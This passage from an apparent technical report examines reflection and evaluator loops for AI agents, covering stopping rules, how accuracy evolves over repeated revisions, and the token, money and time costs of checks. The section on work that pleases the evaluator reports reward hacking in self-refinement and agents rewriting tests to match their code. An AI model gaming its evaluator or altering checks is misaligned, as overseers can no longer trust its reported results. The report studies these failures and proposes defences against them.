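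To find out where reflection helps, a developer needs to run a separate pilot, like the one Vasudev and colleagues recommend, for each type of task. Each pilot would need about 1,250 runs with reflection and 1,250 without to reliably detect a rise in success from 70% to 75%. A few broad categories, such as looking things up, writing code and changing a customer's records, are therefore more practical than dozens of narrow ones.

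Even if an agent has made few errors, some checks should stay on, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. If the airline assistant could also cancel bookings, the harness should check each cancellation before it goes through, even if that check almost never finds a problem.

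## Repeated rounds and when to stop

After an agent revises its work, the harness can check the work again and allow another revision, so it needs a rule for when to end the loop.

### Stopping rules

| The loop ends when | In the airline comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator approves | A reviewer accepts the comparison | It may approve a wrong rule, or never approve at all |
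| A test passes | A program finds a refund rule for each airline | The rule may be there but be wrong |
| The work stops changing | Two versions in a row are identical | The assistant may be repeating the same mistake |
| A limit runs out | The assistant has used four rounds or a set sum of money | The last version may be worse than an earlier one |

AWS's *AGENTPERF02-BP01 Design efficient reasoning pipelines* recommends setting a limit for each type of task, high enough that only runaway loops reach it. Most loops should end sooner, for example when the critic finds nothing to revise or the output passes an automated check. AWS also advises recording why each loop ended. Without that record, nobody can tell approved work from a draft the critic has just rejected, and Confluent's service returns such a draft when it reaches its limit. When a loop reaches its limit, AWS suggests returning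 a partial answer with the gaps marked, or stating that the agent couldn't finish.

In Claude Code, developers can use what Anthropic's *Hooks reference* calls a Stop hook to run a script when Claude finishes responding. The script can let Claude stop, or it can block the stop and give a reason, which Claude receives before going back to work. The script's input also shows whether Claude is already continuing because of an earlier block, so the script can let Claude stop instead of repeatedly blocking it over a condition that will never be met.

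After eight consecutive continuations, the harness overrides the next block and ends the turn. The count resets whenever Claude calls a tool, so the limit stops an agent that keeps replying without calling tools, but an agent that edits a file in every round could go on indefinitely. A developer who wants to limit revisions has to do so separately.

The `/goal` command is a ready-made Stop hook that uses a small model to check whether Claude has met a condition. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the model can judge the condition met, not yet met, or impossible, and the loop ends if it is met or impossible. The model reads only the conversation and can't open files or run commands. Users can add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition, but the harness doesn't count the turns for this. Claude reports its progress, and the model judges from the conversation whether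 the limit has been reached.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a stricter stopping rule from an OpenAI project in which the agent Codex wrote about a million lines of code. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, responds to their comments and repeats this until every agent reviewer is satisfied. Human review is optional, and Lopopolo mentions no limit on rounds.

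Requiring every reviewer to agree makes false approvals rarer but false rejections more common. If four reviewers each independently reject good work 10% of the time, at least one of them will reject it 34% of the time. Requiring agreement also prevents fewer false approvals if the reviewers run on the same model and overlook the same faults.

### What repetition does to accuracy

A simple model shows where a loop is heading. Suppose each round fixes a share *r* of the wrong results and spoils a share *d* of the right ones. These are the recovery and disruption rates from the single-round formula, now applied over and over. If a share *a* of the results is right before a round, then afterwards

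new accuracy = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

If each round spoils a fraction *d* of the correct results and fixes a fraction *r* of the wrong ones, accuracy *a* stops changing when a round spoils as many results as it fixes. This happens when *a* × *d* = (1 − *a*) × *r*, or *a* = *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*). Each round closes a fraction *r* + *d* of the remaining distance to that level.

In the table below, both agents start with 60% of their results right. With the good evaluator, each round corrects 30% of the wrong results and makes 2% of the right ones wrong. With the poor evaluator, each round corrects 10% of the wrong results and makes 15% of the right ones wrong.

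| Rounds | Good evaluator | Poor evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 48.4% |
| 5 | 88.8% | 44.7% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 41.1% |
| No limit | 93.8% | 40.0% |

With the good evaluator, the first three rounds bring just over two thirds of the total gain. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the final level, so an agent that began at 97% would slowly fall to the same 93.8% with this evaluator.

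Real rates can be worse than those of the poor evaluator. When Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash revise its maths answers before any special training, it corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and made 30% of its right ones wrong. If those rates held over repeated revisions, accuracy would fall from 52.6% to about 24%, although the researchers ran only one revision.

#### Published versions of the model

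*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same model and concludes that most answers end up right as long as a round is more likely to fix a wrong answer (*r*) than to spoil a right one (*d*). An agent that is already fairly accurate needs a higher ratio of *r* to *d*. If 80% of its results are right, extra rounds help only when *r* is more than four times *d*. *MarkovScale* (2026) derives general conditions of this kind and reports that the rates were stable enough for accurate predictions.

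This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that *r* and *d* stay constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, using eight language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight question sets. They took two measures from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), one for keeping right answers and one for correcting wrong ones. They measured both in a single round and used the results to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

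Their set-up suited the assumption because the model saw only its latest answer in each round, so round 5 looked much like round 1. But an agent's context window usually fills with old drafts and criticism as the loop continues. The rates can also change because some mistakes are easier to fix than others. Suppose half of the wrong results have a 60% chance of being fixed in each round, and revision never fixes the other half. The first round fixes 30% of the wrong results, but the second fixes only 17% of those that remain. A forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic.

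The two rates also mix up the evaluator's mistakes with the agent's. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, separate them by measuring how often the evaluator approves wrong work, how often it rejects right work, and how often a revision repairs or damages the work it is given. In their model, another revision helps only if the probability that the current version is right is below

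repair rate ÷ (repair rate + damage rate)

This threshold was 95% in their most favourable setting and 29% in a hard one. If a harness estimates that its current version is 60% likely to be right, it should revise it in the first setting but not in the second, so no single confidence threshold is safe for both.

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) shows that accuracy can't fall if the loop never revises a correct version. A loop that stops at the first approval comes closer to meeting this condition than one that always runs five rounds, because it revises a correct version only when the check wrongly rejects it.

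### Loops that end too early or never settle

Stopping at the first approval gives the evaluator repeated chances to approve a mistake. The evaluator from the start of the report misses 25% of wrong steps. If each revision of a rejected mistake fixes it 30% of the time, then in every round the evaluator approves 25% of the remaining mistakes, and the agent fixes 30% of the other 75%, or 22.5%. With no limit on rounds, the evaluator eventually approves about 53% of the mistakes (25 ÷ 47.5). This assumes that each verdict is independent of the last. If the evaluator always overlooked the same mistakes, it would approve only the original 25%.

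In a difficult setting with 500 maths problems, Wu and colleagues found that 55% of the runs contained a revision that turned a right answer into a wrong one. The evaluator judged each version several times, and in 24% of these damaging revisions it approved the wrong answer more often than not.

A loop can also fail in the opposite way, when reviewers keep rejecting the work. Contrast Security ran a review loop on a feature for changing a user's email address. The reviewers saw the same security problem but disagreed about how to fix it. After three rounds and about half an hour, the problem was still there and the list of findings had grown. The loop ended only because it had reached its limit. This was a single run by a software vendor, but it shows how a loop can fail even when its reviewers find a real fault. The agent needed someone to choose between the proposed fixes, which another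 round of criticism couldn't do.

A reviewer can also keep raising new objections. A talk announcement from AI Tinkerers describes an AI code review that reached thirteen passes and was still finding reasons not to release the code. The developer then built a tool that limits the number of passes and freezes the list of required behaviours for each issue. A frozen list makes it harder for a reviewer to raise its demands each round, though it could also exclude a serious problem nobody had thought of. Over-rejection probably also contributed to the trouble in the five-agent team described earlier, whose untrained supervisor more than doubled the number of turns.

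#### Alternating versions and growing complexity

A loop can also alternate between two versions. Johnson, a technical writer, gives the example of an AI editor that replaces a semicolon with a full stop and later changes it back. The example is illustrative, not measured, but this could happen if two reviewers give conflicting feedback or one reviewer has no record of its earlier feedback. A rule that ends the loop when two consecutive versions are identical won't catch this, because each version differs from the one before it. The harness has to compare each new version with all the earlier ones. When an old version comes back, it can end the loop or show the agent both versions and the reasons for each change.

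Work can also grow more complicated with every round. Reviewers tend to ask for additions, such as another test, a special case or a longer explanation, and an agent can satisfy each request without removing anything. The closest evidence comes from the Codex project, where Lopopolo writes that the agent copied existing patterns in the code, including poor ones, and that engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up. The team later wrote down rules for tidy code and had background agents look for violations and propose small repairs. Lopopolo doesn't measure the complexity or separate the effect of repeated review from the effect of writing so much code, so it's unclear how much of the mess came from the loop.

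### When the last version isn't the best

Rajasekaran, the Anthropic engineer behind the app-building harness, sometimes preferred a version from the middle of a run to the final one. Wu and colleagues measured a much larger decline in a test that used 300 maths problems and tightly limited the length of the first answer. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two revisions. The researchers deliberately used a mismatched prompt from the third revision onward, and accuracy had fallen to 12% by the sixth.

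The researchers also compared several ways of ending the loop. One always revised five times and returned the last version. Another, VRR-Stop, estimated the probability that the current version was right and stopped when another revision looked harmful. A third, VRR-Guard, kept the best version so far. Its evaluator judged each version eight times, and a new version had to receive at least five more approvals than the current best to replace it.

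| Setting | No revision | Five revisions | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, hard | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 7B, hard | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, hard | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| MATH-500 problems | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |

The hard settings were designed to make revision harmful, and the models were small and old, so the collapses show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Always revising five times ignores the evaluator's verdicts, so a better evaluator couldn't have improved those runs. In the favourable setting, five revisions beat both of the more careful methods.

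VRR-Stop avoided the collapse with Qwen2.5-3B, but its lead over making no revisions could be due to chance. It failed with Llama because the evaluator approved right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, which made its estimates useless. VRR-Guard did not need those estimates.

Keeping the best version takes little extra compute, but "best" still means the version the evaluator scored highest. If the evaluator's scores are noisy, the top score may reflect luck. The required margin of five approvals reduces this risk. In the Llama setting, keeping the version with the most approvals, without any margin, did 45 points worse. In the other settings, the margin changed the result by −4 to +8 points. However, a harness with a large margin will sometimes discard a real improvement, as in the favourable setting.

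### Work that pleases the evaluator

An agent that revises until an evaluator approves may get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) showed this with essay editing. One copy of a language model rewrote essays while another copy scored them and gave feedback. Over repeated rounds, the scores drifted away from human judgements of the same essays, even though nobody had told the writer to exploit the evaluator. The severity of the problem depended on the model's size and how much context the two copies shared.

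A rising approval rate can hide falling accuracy. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are right, it approves 69% overall. Then suppose several rounds of revision reduce the share of right answers to 60% but make the wrong ones more convincing, so that the evaluator approves half of them. Its overall approval rate rises to 74%, even though accuracy has fallen by 10 points.

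The loop can produce this effect even if the agent never tries to deceive. In each round, the agent revises the mistakes the evaluator flags and leaves the others, so the remaining mistakes are the ones the evaluator is worst at detecting. In the airline comparison, an evaluator that flags vague wording could lead the assistant to write "refundable within 24 hours of booking" for all three airlines, whether or not their pages support it.

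An agent can also pass a test by rewriting it to match the code. Gibbs (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, warns of this and argues that the agent shouldn't be able to change the checks or their expected results. Gibbs offers this as design advice, without measurements. Anthropic's guide to `/goal` suggests adding a constraint to the condition, such as "no other test file is modified". This gives less protection than blocking the changes, since the evaluator sees only the conversation and can't inspect the files.

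A held-out check is stronger because the agent doesn't see it or its results during the loop. For the airline comparison, a person could confirm a few refund rules in advance, and the harness could check each version against them without telling the assistant. If the reviewer's scores rise while the number of correct rules stays the same or falls, the later rounds are probably tailoring the comparison to the reviewer rather than the user. But if the harness sends the failures back to the assistant as feedback, the assistant can start tailoring its work to this check too, and the developer will need a new one.

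### Choosing a limit

The simplest protection is to allow fewer rounds. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 revise programs for ten rounds on 50 tasks. Programs that failed their tests scored 0, and the rest scored up to 1, with higher scores for using less time and memory. The harness kept the best version. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds.

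Hammar and colleagues then worked out when to stop. Another round is worthwhile if the expected improvement is worth more than the round costs. A weak program has more room to improve than a strong one, so the expected gain shrinks as the score rises. Because the harness keeps the best version, the score never falls. Under these conditions, the best policy is to stop as soon as the score reaches a fixed threshold, however many rounds the agent has used. The threshold is higher when quality matters more relative to cost.

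On 50 new tasks, this rule balanced quality and cost better than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six. That held for all three models and all four weightings of quality against cost. The rule can stop immediately if a program is already fast and allow more attempts, up to the limit of ten, if it is slow.

The rule depends on a reliable score, which here came from running the programs. If a model had judged them instead, one mistakenly high score would have ended the loop with a bad program. When only a model's opinion is available, a developer could require a second approval in a fresh conversation before stopping, and set a low limit on rounds in case that approval never comes.

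## What checking costs in tokens, money and time

A check uses more tokens than the evaluator writes in its verdict, because the evaluator first has to read the work it is judging. For an agent, that can mean reading the whole run so far, even if the verdict is only `on_track`.

### Why a short verdict is expensive

Suppose an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt and takes 20 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning and tool results. The model keeps no state between calls, so the harness sends it the whole conversation again at every step. The model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 7,000 at the second and 43,000 at the twentieth. In total it reads 480,000 tokens, although the finished conversation is only 45,000 tokens long.

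With a prompt of *P* tokens and *n* steps that each add *S* tokens, the agent reads

*n* × *P* + *S* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

An evaluator that rereads everything after each step reads slightly more than the agent does, because the history it reads includes the newest step. It reads 7,000 tokens after the first step and 45,000 after the last, for a total of 520,000 over the run. The table compares this with two schedules that use fewer tokens, and with a run twice as long.

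| What reads the text | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 480,000 | 1,760,000 |
| Full-history check after every step | 520,000 | 1,840,000 |
| Full-history check every five steps | 120,000 | 400,000 |
| 3,000-token check of each step against the goal | 60,000 | 120,000 |

Doubling the length of the run multiplies the number of tokens read for checking by about 3.5 if each check covers the full history, but only doubles it if each check is short, covering for example the user's request, the constraints and the latest step. The short check would catch the airline assistant's detour into Qantas points, but not a contradiction between step 3 and step 17.

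Verdicts also add input tokens if they stay in the conversation. Twenty verdicts of 200 tokens each total 4,000 tokens, but they add 76,000 tokens of input if every later step and full-history check includes them.

### What caching changes

Few developers pay full price for all this rereading. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that output tokens usually cost the most, fresh input costs less, and cached input is much cheaper still. Some providers, including Anthropic, also charge for writing text into the cache.

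The next table shows the cost of the 20-step example as the number of fresh input tokens that would cost the same. It assumes that reading cached text costs a tenth as much as fresh input and that writing to the cache costs 25% more than fresh input.

| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reading | 480,000 | 97,000 |
| Full history every step, same conversation | 520,000 | 54,000 |
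| Full history every step, fresh conversation | 520,000 | 104,000 |
| Full history every five steps, same conversation | 120,000 | 14,000 |
| Full history every five steps, fresh conversation | 120,000 | 64,000 |
| Short check of each step, not cached | 60,000 | 60,000 |

A follow-up question in the agent's own conversation is cheap because nearly everything before it is already in the cache. In this example it costs slightly less than the short check, though the short check is cheaper on longer runs.

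An evaluator in a fresh conversation starts with different instructions, so its prompt doesn't match the agent's cache. A different model can't use that cache either. In both cases, the provider has to process the history again for the evaluator, which can then build its own cache. With a check after every step, this nearly doubles the cost, from 54,000 to 104,000 tokens. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) lists a price of $1 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the difference is about five cents per run. That seems a small price for avoiding self-attribution bias, which makes a model more lenient towards work in its own conversation.

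These savings depend on the cache still being there. Bai and colleagues calculated theirs using the provider's rate for text cached for five minutes. Running an evaluator once every half hour might mean paying for the whole history again. The savings also disappear if the harness changes something near the start of the prompt, such as the time of day.

Once caching makes reading cheap, the evaluator's output can become the largest cost. Haiku's output costs five times as much as its fresh input, so twenty 200-token verdicts cost as much as 20,000 input tokens. If the evaluator reasons for 2,000 tokens before each verdict, the reasoning costs as much as 200,000 input tokens, which is more than the combined cost of cached reading for the agent and a same-conversation evaluator.

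#### Where coding agents spend their money

Bai and colleagues recorded eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as they attempted 500 software problems four times each. They broke down the costs for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An output token costs dozens of times as much as a token read from the cache, but the agent reread so much history that cached text was still the largest expense in every phase of the work. In the run they traced step by step, the cost of rereading rose steadily, and costs spiked when the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote something long. A check that opens new evidence will add another spike, and if that evidence stays in the conversation, the agent rereads it for the rest of the run.

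Claude already used about 17% of its rounds for testing and verification, so a harness that adds checks may repeat some of that work.

Spending more did not reliably improve results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi K2.

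A check that stopped hopeless runs could save much of that money. But Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents' confidence during a run barely separated successes from failures, so self-review may be a poor way to decide which runs to stop. Agents are also bad at predicting how many tokens they will use. The correlation between predicted and actual token use was at most 0.39, and every model's predictions were too low.

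### Measured overheads

The overheads reported in earlier sections range from about 15% per task for the method that marks changes on a screen to more than 20-fold for Anthropic's app-building harness, which also added planning and much more building. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead between these extremes for two small open models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. In the plain version, the model acted directly. In the checked version, it first planned, proposed an action and judged the proposal against the company's rules. If it rejected the proposal, it could try again, up to three attempts per turn.

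| Model and setting | Tokens, plain | Tokens, checked | Success, plain | Success, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 32,500 | 90,100 | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 32,100 | 83,300 | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 58,300 | 128,700 | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 52,900 | 107,700 | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The checked agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, and their success rates barely changed. They made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. Tokens rose more than calls because the planning and checking messages also made each prompt longer. The planner accounts for some of the increase, so these figures overstate what checking alone adds. The token figures also count every token equally, and caching would reduce the difference in dollars.

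Some runs use far more tokens than the average. When the evaluator didn't have the company's rules, GLM-4-9B typically used 81,000 tokens on an airline task, but 5% of runs used at least 355,000. Without checks, 5% of runs used at least 129,000. Each rejection leads to another attempt and another check, so a developer who budgets from the average may not allow enough for the longest runs.

#### Reflection with the same tools

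*Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of running the same model on ten sets of tasks. The six methods included direct answers, ReAct and a reflection loop with up to three rounds of criticism and revision. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5 scored 20% with direct answers and 22% with reflection. Reflection used 9.4 times as many tokens as direct answers. The totals imply that the test had 50 questions, so the 2-point gain amounts to one more correct answer.

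Reflection did much better on GAIA, where GPT-5 scored 58% with it and 28% without it, but the reflection loop could search the web and run code, while the direct version couldn't. ReAct, which had the same tools without the added criticism, scored 72%. It used far fewer tokens than reflection, though still 4.0 times as many as the direct version.

| Model | ReAct, average of ten tests | Reflection, average of ten tests |
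|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 46.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.9% | 26.3% |

All four models did worse on average with reflection than with ReAct, despite its higher cost. Much of Qwen3-Max's gap comes from one multiple-choice test, on which it scored 10% with reflection and 66% with ReAct. That looks more like a problem with the answer format than a loss of knowledge. But reflection had one clear success on SEAL, another test that rewards searching, where GPT-5 scored 46% with it and 28% with ReAct. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small program to choose a method for each task, which beat the best single method by an average of 2.8 points.

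### Waiting for the verdict

Checks also take time. *Timely Machine* (2026) describes an agent's total time as the time its model spends generating text plus the time its tools take, summed over all steps. Token counts are therefore a poor guide to how long a user waits, since a slow website can delay an agent that writes very little.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, measured how much time agents spend running the model and using tools, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs these models. On average, the model accounted for 69.4% of the time and the tools for 30.2%. Tool times ranged from about 20 milliseconds to load a page in a simulated shop to 1.2 seconds for a Wikipedia request.

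With caching on, the GPU spent 74.1% of its time generating text and 4.7% reading prompts. Caching cut reading time by 60.1% but the total time for model calls by only 15.7%. Rereading can therefore account for most of what an agent costs while adding little to the time it takes. An evaluator's speed depends mostly on how much it writes, so one that reads a long history and answers with one word may be fairly quick, while one that writes a page of criticism will be slow even if it reads very little.

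Agents' response times were also less predictable than a chatbot's. For ordinary chat, 95% of replies arrived within 9.7 seconds. For ReAct agents, the figure was 20.7 seconds on HotpotQA and 50.8 seconds on the simulated shop.

Extra work also uses computing capacity. The same GPU could handle 6.4 chat requests per second, but only 2.6 HotpotQA tasks or 1.2 shopping tasks. If it draws similar power at full load for all three, an agent's task uses roughly 2.5 to 5 times the electricity of a chat reply, even before reflection is added. Kim and colleagues warn that extra computation brings agents rapidly diminishing returns, and they consider the infrastructure cost unsustainable.

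#### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check makes the agent wait for the result before it continues. If a run has 20 steps of six seconds each, adding a two-second check after every step lengthens it from 120 seconds to 160.

A parallel check runs while the agent carries on. It uses as many tokens as a check the agent waits for, but adds almost no time when the step passes. If one step in the run fails its check, the harness cancels the next step two seconds in and goes back, so it loses about two seconds instead of 40. This works only if the harness can undo whatever the agent did in the meantime. If the airline assistant is about to cancel a booking, it has to wait for the check to finish.

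An agent's other work is harder to run in parallel than checking, because the model needs a tool's result before it can choose the next action, and the tool can't start until the model has chosen. Kim and colleagues tested a design that starts tools while the model is still planning, but the model and the tools ran at the same time for only 18.2% of the total time. A check changes the next step only if it finds a problem, so the agent can start that step while the check runs.

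#### When a check saves time

A check can also shorten a run by preventing useless tool calls. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the confidence-triggered reflection described earlier, estimate that reflecting on an action takes 0.5 to 2 seconds, while loading a heavy web page often takes several. If a two-second check prevents five useless searches of four seconds each, the user waits 18 seconds less.

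Their condition for saving time overall comes down to how many steps the agent avoids. The checks pay for themselves in time if

share of steps avoided > added time per step ÷ (original time per step + added time per step)

If the model normally takes one second per step and reflection raises this to four seconds on 30% of steps, the average step takes 0.9 seconds longer.

| Time per tool call | Steps the agent must avoid to break even |
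|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 47% |
| 1.2 seconds | 29% |
| 5 seconds | 13% |

On ALFWorld tasks that Zhang and colleagues' agent solved both with and without the method, the method cut the average number of steps from 16.2 to 13.7, or about 15%. That would be just enough to offset the delays it adds when tools take five seconds, and far too little with faster tools. Tasks the agent solved only with the method averaged 18.1 steps, though users would presumably accept a longer wait for a task that would otherwise fail. Zhang and colleagues add that sudden delays may make the method unsuitable for live conversation even when it saves time overall.

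### Cost per additional success

A developer who is deciding whether to pay for a check needs to know what each extra success costs:

cost per additional success = extra cost per task ÷ increase in success rate

The formula in the section on interventions gives the change in success. If that change is zero or negative, checking is not worth doing at any price.

Diehl and Lim's experiment from September 2026 provides the numbers for an example. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini 1,000 questions from each of three sets that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The agent saw the titles of 10 or 20 paragraphs and chose which to read. They compared four methods:

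- In the direct method, the agent reads and then answers.
- Their own method, Evidence-Inference Reconstruction (EIR), discards the agent's notes and reasoning once it has finished reading. A fresh call then answers from the question and the source text alone.
- Reflexion allows up to five attempts, with written lessons in between. The harness stopped it as soon as an answer matched the answer key.
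- Step-by-step verification splits the reasoning for every proposed action into three parts and has the model judge each part three times. With the calls to propose the action and split up the reasoning, that makes at least 11 calls per action.

The table shows results averaged over both models and all three question sets. The last column is the extra cost divided by the increase in exactly right answers.

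| Method | Calls per question | Cost per 1,000 questions | Exactly right | Cost per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.24 | $3.11 | 30.9% | – |
| EIR | 4.85 | $7.38 | 54.0% | 1.8 cents |
| Reflexion | 12.41 | $11.49 to $12.74 | 44.8% | 6.0 to 6.9 cents |
| Step-by-step verification | 35.29 | $26.81 | 30.9% | no gain |

EIR costs $4.27 more per 1,000 questions ($7.38 versus $3.11). It raises accuracy by 23.2 points, which is 232 more right answers, so each additional right answer costs about 1.8 cents. Step-by-step verification cost more than eight times as much as answering directly and produced no more right answers.

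Reflexion's figure is too favorable because a real assistant has no answer key to tell it when to stop. About a third of its gain over the direct method was already present on the first attempt, before any reflection. EIR also benefited because the direct method sometimes returned answers that the software couldn't read. On questions where both methods gave readable answers, EIR still did better, but with Haiku on one question set its lead in F1 shrank from 11.2 points to 3.8.

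The answer to one question was the aunt of Humphrey, a medieval English earl. Reflexion and step-by-step verification both found paragraphs naming his mother, Eleanor de Bohun, and her sister Mary. Reflexion used 22 calls over five attempts and gave his mother's name every time. Step-by-step verification used 66 calls and chose an unrelated woman. In a separate demonstration run, EIR got the answer from the same facts in eight calls.

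Later improvements can take many more calls than the first. EIR used about seven extra calls per additional right answer compared with the direct method. Letting it fetch up to two more paragraphs raised accuracy by another 2.1 points but took about 37% more calls, or more than 80 extra calls per additional right answer.

#### Averages and small gains

Zhang and colleagues use a different measure, the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. They argue that reflection lowers this figure on ALFWorld, although each run uses about 1.4 times the tokens. For that to be true, the success rate would have to rise by a factor of more than 1.4. In their main results it rose from 63.6% to 74.3%, a factor of 1.17, so the average success became about 20% more expensive. Each additional success cost even more, about as much as 3.7 runs without reflection (0.4 ÷ 0.107). That may still be well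 worth it if a failed task is expensive.

The extra computation per additional success is also very unstable when the gain is small. In the *Select-then-Solve* test on Humanity's Last Exam, reflection used the equivalent of 8.4 extra direct answers per question for a 2-point gain, or 420 per additional success. If reflection had gotten one fewer question right, the gain would have been zero and the computation per additional success infinite.

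### Other uses of the same budget

Even if a reflection loop improves results, the same money might be better spent on several independent answers, another attempt after a failure, or a better model.

#### Repeated sampling

Generating *N* answers takes about *N* times as much computation as generating one, and ranking them with a verifier adds more, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. All the answers start from the same prompt, so with caching, most of the extra computation goes to generating the output. The harness can request the answers in parallel, whereas a revision has to wait for the criticism.

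In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, sampling beat routine reflection on WebShop as well as on ALFWorld, by 37.1% to 33.4%. The sampling method voted over six samples at every step, which probably took more compute than one reflection, so the two methods weren't compared at equal compute. Huang and colleagues' 2023 comparison of majority voting and debate came closer to equal compute, and voting did better there too.

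Sampling can waste money too. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that spreading extra samples evenly over an agent's steps gave inconsistent gains and used computation inefficiently. Its method uses more computation only when the first few proposed actions differ. Voting also works only if a program can tell whether answers match, as it can with numbers or clicks. Five versions of an airline comparison will be worded differently even if they state the same rules, so the harness would have to take a separate vote on each rule.

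#### Plain retries

If a reliable test can identify failures, the harness can rerun the agent on only the tasks that failed. Each additional success then costs the price of a run divided by the chance that a retry succeeds. At $0.50 per run and a 25% chance, that is $2. A reflection step between attempts is worthwhile only if it raises that chance enough to cover its own cost. If writing a lesson costs $0.10, the chance has to rise from 25% to more than 30%.

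This arithmetic favours retries when failures are partly bad luck, but much less when the agent makes the same mistake every time, as with Humphrey's aunt. On *Reflexion*'s hard Rust problems, for example, retries helped only when the agent also had its written lessons. Retries also need a reliable test to identify which runs to repeat. Without one, the developer has to pay for an evaluator.

#### A stronger model or more reasoning

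If reflection uses 9.4 times the tokens of a direct answer, a model that costs up to nine times as much per token could answer directly for less money, provided its direct answers are about as long as the cheaper model's. In *Select-then-Solve*, GPT-5's direct answers averaged 51.8% over the ten tests. Qwen3-Max's best average with any of the six methods was 46.5%, and Qwen3-30B's was 26.9%. Gemini 3 Flash came close to GPT-5, averaging 51.6% when it reasoned step by step in a single call.

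The price per token can be misleading, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same work. On the software problems that Bai and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Kimi K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy of the eight models, so switching from it to GPT-5 would have reduced token use and improved the results. Adding checks to a harness can do both only if the checks prevent more work than they create.

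Many providers also let developers choose how much a model reasons before it answers. A higher setting makes the model generate more tokens but doesn't require a separate evaluator to reread the history. The setting works differently from model to model, and providers don't always disclose how, according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). Developers can compare a higher setting with reflection by running the same tasks with each and calculating the cost per additional success.
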